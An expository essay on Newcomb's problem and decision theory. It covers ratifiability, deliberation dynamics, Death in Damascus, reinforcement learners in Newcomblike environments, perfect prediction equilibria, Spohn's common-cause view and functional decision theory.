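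An agent may also know all its reasons without having worked out what they imply. Suppose a calculator has multiplied two long numbers and the printed answer is in a sealed envelope. You know both numbers, but not whether the hundreds digit of the answer is odd. If you do the multiplication and get an odd digit, you gain evidence that the printed digit is odd, even though you already knew the numbers and your work didn't cause the printout. A Predictor that models the agent's reasoning has already done the same kind of calculation as the agent. While the agent is still reasoning, its conclusion is evidence about the Predictor's conclusion, so the act is still informative even if the agent knows all its reasons.

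A Predictor that models the agent's reasoning to the end foresees a last-minute switch to two-boxing, so an inclination to one-box that the agent is about to abandon is no evidence of a full box. Otherwise, Eells's defence might still apply at the last moment. An agent that has almost settled on one-boxing could infer from this that the box is probably full. Leaving the $1,000 behind would then seem to add no good news, so the agent might as well take it, as some of Gardner's readers planned to do.

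## Where does deliberation settle if each step changes the expected prediction?

An agent that watches its own leanings may find it hard to reach a decision. When it leans toward one act, it changes its estimate of what the Predictor expected, and the other act then looks better. Richard Jeffrey, whose theory gave rise to EDT, added a test for such cases in 1983, because Newcomb's problem had convinced him that the act with the best news value is not always the right one. The test requires that an agent still rate an act highest after finally deciding on it. Jeffrey called an act that passes ratifiable.

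### Choices that survive being made

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives an exact definition. Let U(B | A) be the causal expected value of act B, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have if it were sure of doing A. Then A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as large as U(B | A) for every alternative B. (Raleigh's "stable" acts meet the same condition.) With a Predictor that is right 95% of the time, Newcomb's problem gives these values:

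| | Agent sure it will one-box (box 95% likely to be full) | Agent sure it will two-box (box 5% likely to be full) |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of one-boxing** | $950,000 | $50,000 |
| **Value of two-boxing** | $951,000 | $51,000 |

EDT compares the $950,000 at the top left with the $51,000 at the bottom right. Ratifiability compares the two values in each column, and two-boxing is $1,000 ahead in both. An agent that has decided to one-box will therefore wish it were taking both boxes. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable act, because it is the only one the agent still prefers after deciding on it.

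Jeffrey designed his theory to do without causal concepts. Skyrms points out that ratifiability brings them back, because we can't apply its definition without separating the agent's acts from the states of the world that those acts don't influence.

### Deliberation in small steps

Ratifiability tests an act the agent is already sure of, but it doesn't tell us how the agent gets there. Skyrms also developed a model of deliberation as a gradual process. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, sets it out, with CDT as the theory in use:

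1. The agent starts with a probability for each of its acts, and a matching probability for each prediction.
2. It works out the causal expected value of each act, holding the probabilities of the predictions fixed.
3. It raises the probability of acts that look better than its present expectation of how things will turn out, and lowers the probability of others.
4. It adjusts the probabilities of the predictions to fit, and returns to step 2.

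Skyrms says that rules of this kind "seek the good". Deliberation is in equilibrium when step 3 gives the agent no reason to change anything. (The model assumes that agents can have probabilities for their own acts, which Levi and Spohn deny.)

Suppose a CDT agent faces the 95% accurate Predictor and starts out 90% sure that it will one-box. The probability of a full box is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%.

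| Probability of one-boxing | Probability of a full box | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | $860,000 | $861,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 10% | 14% | $140,000 | $141,000 |
| 0% | 5% | $50,000 | $51,000 |

Two-boxing is $1,000 ahead in every row, so the agent keeps moving toward it and stops only when it is certain to two-box, which is the only equilibrium. Each step looks like an improvement of $1,000, yet the agent's expected payoff falls from about $860,000 to $51,000 as it deliberates. A follower of CDT will reply that the agent has only learned what sort of agent it is, and therefore what the Predictor probably did, and that deliberating hasn't taken any money out of the box.

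An agent that knows itself well enough doesn't go through these changes in belief. Suppose it knows that it will think further and then perform whichever act has the highest causal expected value, and that it also knows how it would break a tie. Skyrms proves that it must then already be sure of performing a ratifiable act. If several possible results of its thinking would lead it to A, then A is the best act given each of those results. A is therefore also the best act given that one of them occurs, which is all the agent learns when it learns that it will do A. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent must give one-boxing a probability of zero from the start. The probability of a full box given one-boxing is then undefined, which is the problem Maitzen and Wilson worried about.

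### What if the deliberator follows EDT?

The same model can describe an agent who follows EDT, which lets us test Eells's claim that knowing one's own reasons leads even this agent to two-box. Let g be how much one-boxing raises the probability of a full box. The agent leans toward one-boxing whenever g is above 0.001. With the 95% accurate Predictor, g starts at 0.9. If it stays there, the agent ends up one-boxing.

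On Eells's view, g shrinks as the agent learns about its own beliefs and desires. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains how Skyrms formalized this by assuming that g falls smoothly to zero as the agent's probability for either act approaches 1. For example, let x be the probability of one-boxing and g = 3.6x(1 − x), which is 0.9 when x is 50%. An agent that starts at 50% moves toward one-boxing until x reaches about 99.97%, where g has fallen to 0.001. The two acts then have the same value, so deliberation stops. The agent becomes certain to two-box only if it was almost certain to do so at the start. So Eells's defence doesn't reliably bring EDT into line with CDT.

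Huttegger keeps the rule that probability moves toward the better-looking act, but rejects the assumption that g depends on how sure the agent is of its choice. He lets g shrink for as long as the agent keeps reflecting, even while the two acts are tied. If g starts at 0.9 and halves each round, it falls below 0.001 after ten rounds. The agent may have been moving toward one-boxing until then, but it now reverses and ends up certain to two-box. On this account, the agent at Skyrms's stopping point had stopped deliberating too soon, because a correlation between act and box meant it might still have something to learn.

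The revision depends on whether g goes to zero, and the agent may have good reason to think it won't. Huttegger accepts that his result can fail if you believe the Predictor knows more about how you make decisions than you do. He replies that such an agent doesn't act with "integrity", because it thinks something other than its beliefs, desires and decision rule affects what it does. But the story gives the agent no assurance that knowing its own reasons will bring g below 0.001. David Lewis had already objected to Eells that decision theory should also advise people who don't know themselves perfectly, and Huttegger answers that he is comparing the two theories at their best.

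If the agent believes the Predictor is infallible, it gives a wrong prediction a probability of zero, so it should be willing to give away a ticket that pays $1 if the prediction is wrong. If deliberation later raised that probability, the agent would pay to get the ticket back and would lose money whatever happened. Skyrms uses this argument to show that in some games no coherent process of deliberation can make the two theories agree. In Newcomb's problem, it means that g stays at 1 however long the agent deliberates, as long as both acts have positive probability.

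### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the agent expects the predictor to have done. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed a case in which CDT's recommendation depends on what the agent expects. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death is surprised to see him there, because their appointment is in Aleppo the next day, but tells him only that he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him.

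Suppose the man knows that Death's appointment book was drawn up weeks ago from highly reliable predictions. If he expects to stay in Damascus, he should think that Death will be there, so Aleppo looks better. But if he expects to go to Aleppo, Damascus looks better, so neither act is ratifiable. He is in the same position as the contrary agent, even though he only wants to live and has no wish to prove anyone wrong.

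Let survival be worth 10, death 0, and the journey to Aleppo −1, and let p be the man's probability of staying in Damascus. If he regards Death as infallible, p is also his probability that Death will be in Damascus. Staying then has an expected value of 10(1 − p), and travelling has an expected value of 10p − 1. These are equal when 20p = 11, so his deliberation settles at the equilibrium p = 0.55, where each act has an expected value of 4.5. If the journey carried no penalty, the equilibrium would be at p = 0.5.

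Suppose that he starts at p = 0.9 and moves p by 0.02 for each unit of difference between the two values.

| Step | Probability of staying | Value of staying | Value of travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Limit | 0.55 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Whether deliberation settles can depend on the size of the steps. If he moves p by 0.1 for each unit of difference, he alternates between 0.9 and 0.2 forever. Armendt notes that deliberation in separate steps can swing back and forth like this, but that it will reach equilibrium if, for instance, the adjustments shrink suitably over time.

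The equilibrium also depends on how reliable Death is. The man prefers to stay unless he thinks it more than 55% likely that Death will be in Damascus. If Death is right 95% of the time, the equilibrium probability of staying rises only from 0.55 to about 0.56. If Death is right 60% of the time, it is 0.75. If Death is right no more than 55% of the time, the man can be certain of staying without coming to prefer Aleppo, so staying is ratifiable and the instability disappears. Deliberation is therefore unstable only when the predictor is reliable enough to outweigh whatever else favours one of the acts.

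### The Meta-Newcomb problem

Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (2001) modifies Newcomb's problem so that the choice is unstable for a follower of CDT. About half the time, the Predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty before the agent chooses, as usual. Otherwise, it waits until the agent has chosen and puts in the million only if the agent one-boxed. A Metapredictor with an excellent record of predicting both the agent and the Predictor tells the agent that either the agent will two-box and the Predictor will move afterwards, or the agent will one-box and the Predictor has already moved.

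If the agent expects to two-box, it should think that the Predictor is still waiting for its choice. That choice will cause the box to be full or empty, so CDT recommends one-boxing. But if the agent expects to one-box, it should think that the contents are already settled, so CDT recommends two-boxing. Bostrom concludes that each preliminary decision undermines itself, "and so on ad infinitum". A follower of EDT takes only the opaque box and gets the million.

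In Skyrms's model, an agent that fully believes the Metapredictor and adjusts its beliefs gradually settles at a 99.9% probability of one-boxing. It goes back and forth without end only if it jumps to certainty at every step. Let x be the agent's probability of one-boxing, which is also its probability that the Predictor has already moved. Two-boxing brings $1,000 more than one-boxing if the Predictor has moved and $999,000 less if it hasn't. The two acts are therefore equally good when 1,000x = 999,000(1 − x), which gives x = 0.999.

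Even that remaining doubt depends on trusting the Metapredictor completely. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the Metapredictor's statement is false. When it is sure it will one-box, it still gives a 5% probability to the Predictor waiting to see what it does. One-boxing is then better by 0.05 × $999,000 − 0.95 × $1,000, or $49,000, so it is ratifiable, and a follower of CDT can choose it without second thoughts. An "excellent track record" below 99.9% accuracy isn't good enough to produce Bostrom's regress, at least with these sums of money.

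### Is a settled state of mind a decision?

The man in Damascus can reach the equilibrium at 0.55 and still not have decided where to spend tomorrow. Philosophers disagree about what purpose this kind of equilibrium serves.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, holds that rational people shouldn't be able to foresee regretting their decisions. In an example he takes from Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He gives himself only a 1% chance of being a psychopath, so pressing is worth 8.9. But given that he presses, he is 90% likely to be one. As soon as he is sure that he will press, pressing is worth −89, and he regrets his decision before carrying it out.

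Arntzenius argues that Johnny should end his deliberation in equilibrium. Suppose Johnny is never a psychopath if he doesn't press. Then pressing and not pressing are equally good when his probability of being a psychopath is 1/11 and his probability of pressing is 10/99, or about 10%. (Arntzenius prints 9/110 and 10/110, but pressing would still be worth 1 with those figures.) Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Grunberg and Modigliani also used for public forecasts, guarantees that such an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many acts and states and the agent's beliefs change continuously.

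On this view, a "mixed decision" is a set of probabilities for one's own acts at the end of deliberation. Arntzenius admits that it is "odd, to say the least" for decision theory to evaluate those probabilities rather than the acts themselves, but he accepts this because he finds the alternative worse. We don't normally have a chance device in our heads that we could set to 10% and let act for us. If we did, setting it would be a new option in a different decision problem.

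James Joyce also thinks that the agent should deliberate to equilibrium, but he bases this on information rather than regret. According to Armendt, Joyce holds that an agent should use all the freely available relevant information before it acts. In Damascus, each step of deliberation provides new evidence about where Death will be, until the man reaches equilibrium. The acts that remain are then tied, and he may pick any of them. Joyce accepts that the man will regret whichever city he picks.

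Armendt agrees that this is good advice but denies that CDT requires it. He thinks CDT evaluates the acts correctly at every moment, given the agent's beliefs at that moment, and that further thinking may not be worth the time. Egan regards pressing the button as clearly irrational and faults CDT for endorsing it. Armendt can reply that CDT endorses pressing only while Johnny thinks he is unlikely to be a psychopath. Once Johnny expects to press and has taken account of what that indicates, CDT endorses not pressing. Armendt advises anyone who recognises a problem of this kind to "just pick".

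The blog post *Dicing with death* points out that if deliberation leaves the man exactly undecided between Damascus and Aleppo, something other than deliberation has to break the tie. But once he has picked Aleppo and notices this, he has new evidence about Death, and Damascus looks better again. He can stay in equilibrium only if he doesn't find out which way he is going until it is too late to change his mind. *Dynamic Deliberation*, a 1993 paper, interprets the equilibrium more modestly, as the best estimate of how likely each act would be if the agent had to choose in that state. On this reading, the equilibrium predicts the choice but doesn't give a reason for it.

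At equilibrium, the causal value of each city also differs from the value of the outcome the man expects. Suppose that travel is free and that Death is right 95% of the time. At p = 0.5, the man thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so each city has a causal expected value of 5. But he also believes Death will find him 95% of the time wherever he goes, so the outcome he expects is worth only 0.5. The LessWrong article *Death in Damascus* shows how a similar discrepancy can lose him money. When he chooses a city, he may also buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. A CDT agent that doesn't update its beliefs while choosing will buy the ticket, then realise where Death must be and sell it back for a cent.

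Continuing to deliberate until he reaches equilibrium doesn't save him the 99 cents. If he chooses the city and the ticket together, he multiplies the $11 by the 50% chance that Death is in the other city, so the ticket seems to be worth $5.50. If he instead used his chance of surviving, he would value the ticket at 55 cents and refuse it. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) argues that in many such cases Arntzenius's solution depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities, but tentatively defends Joyce's version.

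Sometimes indecision itself does the harm. Schwarz imagines that Death is right only 60% of the time, but that Death's sister is watching and will kill anyone who ends up undecided. The man has a 40% chance of surviving if he firmly chooses either city, and no chance if he deliberates until he reaches equilibrium. It seems he should choose firmly, though neither choice is ratifiable. Arntzenius excludes predictors whose behaviour jumps suddenly with the agent's probabilities, on the ground that the laws of physics are probably continuous. This doesn't exclude the sister, because she could become gradually more dangerous as the man's probability of staying approached 50%, and he would still do better to avoid that point.

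### The Predictor as a player

Game theory offers another reason to look for an equilibrium. If the Predictor is a second player who wants to predict correctly, the solution should be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays fixed. Harper connected ratifiability with game theory in this way, and Brian Weatherson has also argued for treating predictors as players.

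In Newcomb's problem, the only pair of moves that neither the agent nor the predictor would want to change is two-boxing and an empty box. Gupta's revision process also led there from every starting guess. In Death in Damascus, no pair of definite moves is stable, because either Death or the man would want to change cities. Armendt reports Harper's suggestion that the man should toss a coin or randomise in some other way. With free travel, an even mixture of the two cities is ratifiable, although neither city is ratifiable on its own.

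Randomising works if Death can predict only the probabilities, because the man then survives half the time. If he merely assigns a 50% probability to staying, and Death can foresee his final choice, he almost always dies. But the story may not allow him to randomise. In Paul Weirich's version, Death knows if the man uses a random device and changes plans to find him. Skyrms adds that a hostile predictor might foresee how the coin will land, or that the disadvantages of randomising might outweigh its benefit.

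The game can also have a different equilibrium from the one that deliberation reaches. Suppose again that travel lowers the man's payoff by 1, and that Death scores a point for finding him. The man will randomize only if Death goes to Damascus with probability 0.55, as before. But Death will randomize only if the man stays with probability 0.5. In the deliberation model the man stays with probability 0.55, because his beliefs about Death have to mirror his beliefs about himself. In the game, Death chooses his own strategy, which only has to be a best reply to the man's.

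Arntzenius explains when the two kinds of equilibrium do coincide. The players must start with the same probabilities for everyone's acts, know one another's rules for updating them, and regard their acts as uncorrelated. A good Predictor fails the last condition, since its predictions are correlated with the agent's choices. Skyrms has a more general result that allows for correlation. If each player is sure of performing a ratifiable act, the players are in a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody who privately learned their own part would want to depart from it. (All these equilibria hold the prediction fixed while comparing acts, and letting it vary with the choice gives different ones.)

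An agent may also have more than one equilibrium. Skyrms describes a "Nice Demon" who rewards the agent for doing what the demon predicted, paying 1 for act A and 2 for act B. Both acts are ratifiable. An agent that starts with a probability of 0.9 that the demon predicted A values A at 0.9 and B at 0.2, so it moves toward A and ends up with 1. Only an agent that starts with a probability below two-thirds will reach B and get 2. Arntzenius adds a rule that an ideally rational agent is always in the best available equilibrium. The steps of deliberation don't justify this rule, because they can lead to the worse equilibrium.

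### Learners that settle by trial and error

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied programs that learn from rewards which action to take, without reasoning about predictors. Such a program follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. In the standard theory, the reward and the next state depend on the current state and the action. Bell and colleagues let them depend directly on the policy as well, and call the result a Newcomblike decision process. For example, if a self-driving car always drives cautiously, other drivers who know this cut it off more often, so caution works less well as a policy than it did in occasional trials.

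Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller payoffs. Let p be the policy's probability of one-boxing. The opaque box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty, and two-boxing always adds 5. One-boxing therefore earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. The policy's average reward is p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p. Always one-boxing is the best policy and earns 10, although two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing on average under any given policy.

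Bell and colleagues consider learners that estimate a value for each action from experience and come to favour the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that uses only actions that are best given that policy. The proof assumes that in the long run the learner almost always takes an action it rates highest or nearly highest, and that its estimates become accurate if the policy converges. If the policy used an inferior action, accurate estimates would eventually rate that action lower, and the learner would take it less and less.

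In this Newcomb problem, the learner can therefore converge only to two-boxing, where it earns 5 instead of 10. Suppose it one-boxes 99% of the time. The box is then nearly always full, even when the learner two-boxes, so two-boxing earns 14.9 on average and one-boxing earns 9.9. The learner starts to two-box more often, and the box is full less often. It goes through the same steps as a deliberating follower of CDT, without having any concept of causation.

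This result depends on two features of the set-up. First, the Predictor responds to the policy, not to the particular action, so it does not foresee when the learner will experiment with two-boxing. If it could foresee each action with 95% accuracy, two-boxing would usually go with an empty box even when the learner was only experimenting. Bell and colleagues note that this case is an ordinary learning problem, and in it the same learner would learn to one-box. Second, the learner must keep experimenting. If it stops trying two-boxing, it may never discover the extra 5, and the theorem then requires only that the actions it does take are equally good, which is true if it always one-boxes.

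Every process whose rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy has at least one ratifiable policy, but a learner may not be able to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner nearly always takes the action it rates highest and takes another with a small probability ε, so it cannot choose evenly and never converges. A softmax learner can mix because it favours better actions to a degree set by a temperature, which falls over time. Yet Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which even this learner almost surely fails to converge. That problem's only ratifiable policy is to choose all three actions with equal probability, and the rewards push the learner away whenever it gets close.

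Simulations of Death in Damascus were more encouraging. Bell and colleagues used a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, which makes going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time the only ratifiable policy and also the best one. They ran a softmax learner at least 20,000 times for each cooling rate, with 5,000 rounds per run, and it reliably reached this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

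The learners did worse at a form of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, against an opponent that always uses the learner's own policy. In five runs, an ε-greedy learner switched between rock, paper and scissors in ever longer cycles, so even the overall share of each action showed no sign of settling. Bell and colleagues believe that neither kind of learner converges in this game, but they couldn't prove it.

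When a learner does settle, its policy may be the best one available, as in Damascus, or the worst, as in Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem. Ratifiability alone doesn't distinguish these cases, because it checks each action against a fixed policy. Bell and colleagues point out that in earlier studies of learning in such problems, the learner usually assigned values to whole policies and settled on the best of those it considered. In their Newcomb problem, such a learner would compare policies by the formula 5 + 5p and always one-box.

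## What should one choose if the prediction would have matched any choice?

A learner that assigns values to whole policies one-boxes in Bell and colleagues' problem, because its policy affects how often the box is full. Someone who faces the boxes only once can reason similarly, by assuming that a different choice would have come with a different prediction. Suppose you one-box and find the million. A follower of CDT thinks that if you had taken both boxes, you would have received $1,001,000. If the prediction would have matched either choice, the Predictor would have foreseen two-boxing and you would have left with $1,000.

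In *Contingent free choice*, Fourny (2019) describes the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers using David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened. On this account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in the closest possible world where A is true, meaning the one most like ours. Both sides agree that you one-boxed and that the Predictor expected it, but they disagree about the closest world in which you two-box. Two-boxers hold the past fixed, so the Predictor is wrong in that world, while one-boxers hold the Predictor's accuracy fixed, so the prediction is different. Fourny calls the two-boxers' assumption "independent free choice" and the one-boxers' "contingent free choice". Under contingent free choice, you could still have acted otherwise, but the prediction would then have been different too.

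In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) calculates the payoffs under each assumption. Let q be the probability that the box is full.

| Assumption | Chance of a full box if you one-boxed | Chance of a full box if you two-boxed | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same prediction either way** | q | q | $1,000,000q | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |
| **Prediction would have matched** | 1 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

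If the Predictor is perfect, EDT also gives the figures in the second row, but it calculates them from conditional probabilities. The two approaches differ if you are certain that you will two-box, because the probability of a full box given one-boxing is then undefined, while you can still ask what would have been in the box if you had one-boxed.

The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argued that one event can depend counterfactually on another without being caused by it. Fourny illustrates this with entangled particles. If two distant physicists measure such a pair along the same axis, they get the same result, and if one had got a different result, the other would have too. This shows that such dependence exists, but one-boxers need it to hold for choices, and neither physicist chooses the result. Similarly, if the barometer had fallen, a storm would have been coming, yet nobody can bring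 on a storm by turning the needle. Lewis's measure of closeness between possible worlds doesn't help one-boxers either. As Fourny notes, Lewis counted worlds as closer the more of space and time they share exactly. A world with a different prediction departs from ours before the choice, so it is less close than one that differs only from the choice onward.

### Outcomes that survive being foreseen

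*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) applies the one-boxers' assumption to games in which players take turns. The game must be finite and have no chance moves, every player must see all earlier moves, and no player may be indifferent between two outcomes. The players have common knowledge of their rationality, of how the game will end and of the reasoning that leads there, meaning that they all know these things, know that they all know them, and so on. Each player also assumes that if they had moved differently, the others would have foreseen that move just as well.

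The players then ask which outcome they could all foresee and still bring about. They start at the first move and apply two rules:

1. Rule out an outcome if the player whose turn it is, foreseeing that outcome, could move to another branch where every remaining outcome is better for that player.
2. If every remaining outcome in one branch is better for that player than every remaining outcome in the others, the player takes that branch. Rule out the rest and go on to the next move.

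In one of their examples, Peter decides whether to trust Mary. If he stops, both get 0. If he continues, Mary can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or betray him, which gives her 2 and leaves him with −1.

Ordinary backward reasoning begins with the last move. Mary would betray Peter, because that gets her 2 instead of 1. Peter expects this, so he stops and both get 0.

Suppose instead that prediction is perfect and both players foresee betrayal. Peter would then stop, because 0 is better than −1, and the betrayal would never happen. The first rule therefore excludes it. If Peter continues, the only remaining outcome is that Mary cooperates and both get 1. That is better than the 0 he gets by stopping, so he continues.

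The possibility of stopping rules out betrayal even though Peter doesn't in fact stop. The argument is an ordinary proof by contradiction, in which "If they foresaw betrayal, Peter would stop" only describes what would follow from an assumption that turns out to be false.

It is harder to explain why Mary doesn't take the 2 once Peter has continued. She is like someone who sees that both transparent boxes are full, and both CDT and EDT would have her take the larger amount. According to Fourny and colleagues, she should reason that if she were to betray Peter, he would have foreseen it and stopped, so she wouldn't have a move. A two-boxer will answer that she does have a move, and that betraying Peter would just mean he had made a mistake. The argument rules out betrayal only because it assumes that Peter's prediction can't be wrong.

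The same method works in longer games. Suppose Peter and Mary take turns deciding whether to take a pot that starts at $1 and grows by $1 each time someone leaves it. If the pot reaches $5, it goes to Peter. Whoever doesn't get the pot receives a smaller sum, which also grows.

| Who takes the pot | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Peter, at $1** | $1 | $0 |
| **Mary, at $2** | $0 | $2 |
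| **Peter, at $3** | $3 | $1 |
| **Mary, at $4** | $2 | $4 |
| **Peter, at $5** | $5 | $3 |

By backward reasoning, Mary would take the pot at $4, so Peter would take it at $3, so Mary would take it at $2, so Peter takes it at $1. Under perfect prediction, nobody can foresee Mary taking the pot at $2, because Peter would take it at $1 first. Nobody can foresee her taking it at $4 either, because Peter would take it at $3 first. Every other possible outcome gives Peter more than $1, so he leaves the pot, and so does Mary. The pot therefore grows to $5, and both players end up with $3 or more.

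Backward reasoning has a well-known difficulty in such games. It relies on what a rational Mary would do at $2, but if the reasoning is right, rational players never get to $2. If Mary did get that turn, she would have evidence that Peter doesn't reason as the argument assumes. Perfect prediction avoids this problem because it doesn't specify what players do at points they never reach.

Fourny and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has exactly one perfect prediction equilibrium. At each move, the best remaining outcome for the player whose turn it is can't be ruled out, because no other branch offers that player anything better. If outcomes remained in two branches, the worst of them for that player would be in one branch and everything left in the other would be better, so the first rule would exclude that worst outcome. Outcomes therefore remain in exactly one branch after each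 move.

The equilibrium is also Pareto-optimal, which means that no other outcome is better for everyone. Any such outcome would have been ruled out at some player's move because that player could be sure of something better. But the equilibrium gives that player at least as much as they could be sure of, so the other outcome would be worse for them.

But a player can do worse than under backward reasoning. Suppose Mary gets 1.5 if Peter stops, and the other payoffs stay the same. Backward reasoning gives Peter 0 and Mary 1.5. Perfect prediction still gives each of them 1, so Mary is 0.5 worse off because Peter can trust her.

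Fourny and colleagues add that the players don't need to be perfect predictors, as long as both believe they are. If only Peter believes it, he continues the game, Mary betrays him, and he ends up with −1.

### When nobody moves first

Fourny extends the idea to games in which the players choose at the same time. In each round, the players work out the least that each of their acts could give them, counting only the outcomes not yet excluded. They then exclude any outcome that gives a player less than the highest of that player's guaranteed minimums.

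In the twins' Prisoner's Dilemma, the players get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets nothing. Defecting guarantees at least 1, so the players can exclude the two outcomes in which somebody gets nothing. Among the remaining outcomes, cooperating guarantees 10 and defecting only 1, so they can also exclude mutual defection, which leaves only mutual cooperation. The argument doesn't depend on the players being twins, so it also applies when their options and payoffs differ.

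As before, any outcome this procedure leaves is unique and Pareto-optimal, but the procedure may leave none. Fourny reports trying about 12 million games with three options for each player, of which 9 million had an equilibrium. Even a game with two options for each player may have no equilibrium. Suppose Ann prefers the cinema and Ben prefers a concert, but both would rather go together. In each cell, Ann's payoff comes first.

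| | Ben: cinema | Ben: concert |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: cinema** | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Ann: concert** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Ann can guarantee herself 2 by choosing the cinema, and Ben can guarantee himself 2 by choosing the concert, which excludes the outcome that gives them 1 each. Ann is now guaranteed 3 at the concert and Ben is guaranteed 3 at the cinema, which excludes the outcome that gives them 2 each and leaves two outcomes. Ann can now be sure of 4 at the cinema, which excludes the concert, and Ben can be sure of 4 at the concert, which excludes the cinema, so no outcome remains. If they foresaw a trip to the cinema, Ben would think that Ann would have joined him if he had chosen the concert. If they foresaw a trip to the concert, Ann would think that Ben would have joined her if she had chosen the cinema.

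The circular reasoning defeats itself, even though neither Ann nor Ben is trying to defy a prediction. The rules for games with turns lead both of them to the cinema if Ann moves first and to the concert if Ben does. So without an order of moves, there may be no outcome that they would still choose after foreseeing it. By contrast, going to the cinema together and going to the concert together are both Nash equilibria, because neither Ann nor Ben would want to go elsewhere alone.

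### Spohn's common cause

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed a less demanding idea, the dependency equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over combinations of the players' acts. Each player calculates an act's expected payoff from the probabilities of the others' acts *given* that act. The distribution is an equilibrium if every act with a positive probability has at least as high an expected payoff as any other act open to the same player. A ratifiable act, by contrast, is best when the agent holds the probabilities of the predictions fixed. Because the conditional payoff of an act with zero probability is undefined, Spohn uses distributions that give every combination of acts a positive probability and takes the limit as they approach the equilibrium.

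In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium if a player who defected would almost always meet another defector. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. If we treat the Predictor as a player who wants to be right, Newcomb's problem also has two, one-boxing with a full box and two-boxing with an empty one. Dependency equilibria therefore allow one-boxing, but they don't require it or explain why acts and predictions are correlated.

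Spohn had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he gives a causal explanation of the correlation and argues that even followers of CDT should one-box. He had come to think that two-boxers who complain that the game rewards irrationality have a poor conception of rationality.

His argument is clearest in the toxin puzzle, which rewards intending to drink a toxin, not drinking it. In his version, you get $10,000 if a brain scanner detects the intention by midnight. At noon the next day, you will have no reason to drink. But Spohn points out that the reward is for being decided before midnight, and being decided includes refusing to reconsider. That decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Since $10,000 is worth more to you than avoiding a few hours of sickness, you should decide to drink, and at noon you drink without reconsidering.

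Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. He separates the act of taking one or two boxes from the agent's decision, which he defines as the whole state of beliefs and desires that leads to the act. On Eells's view, an earlier factor causes the prediction and also influences the decision. Spohn suggests that the decision itself causes the prediction. Deciding to one-box then makes sense because the decision causes the opaque box to be full, without any backward causation.

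He draws the same contrast for smoking. If a gene causes the cancer, resisting the desire to smoke achieves nothing. If the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person should avoid having the desire, and so should not smoke.

Spohn acknowledges that the weak point in his argument is timing. You may first hear about the boxes after the Predictor has filled them, when it is too late for your decision to cause the prediction. He replies that you may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discover this by deliberating, just as you believed there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked.

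That seems possible for someone who has always been committed, but it isn't a reason for someone who is still undecided once the boxes are already full or empty. If this person finds no earlier commitment, CDT still recommends taking both boxes. Spohn could say that the person wasn't fully rational earlier, but that doesn't help them choose now.

### The output of a shared function

Functional decision theory (FDT) doesn't need an early decision. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) starts from the idea that the agent and the Predictor evaluate the same function. It compares them to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, both will display 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, even though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two systems computing the same function "subjunctively depends" on that function.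 An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results wherever the function is evaluated. Agents following Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory also choose as if they were determining the output of the abstract computation they carry out.

We can see how FDT differs from CDT by comparing their formulas:

```
CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises
               E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x )

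FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises
               E( V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a) )
```

P stands for the agent's probabilities, x for what it has observed, V for the utility of the outcome and E for the expected value. G is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The operation "do" sets one variable to a chosen value and recalculates only the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows. Causal decision theory (CDT) sets the physical act. Functional decision theory (FDT) sets the output of the decision function, and G contains arrows from this output to both the act and the prediction.

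With a Predictor that is right 99% of the time, the FDT agent first sets the output to "one-box". The box is then 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. The agent then sets the output to "two-box". The box is now only 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing is worth $11,000. The agent one-boxes because that is worth more.

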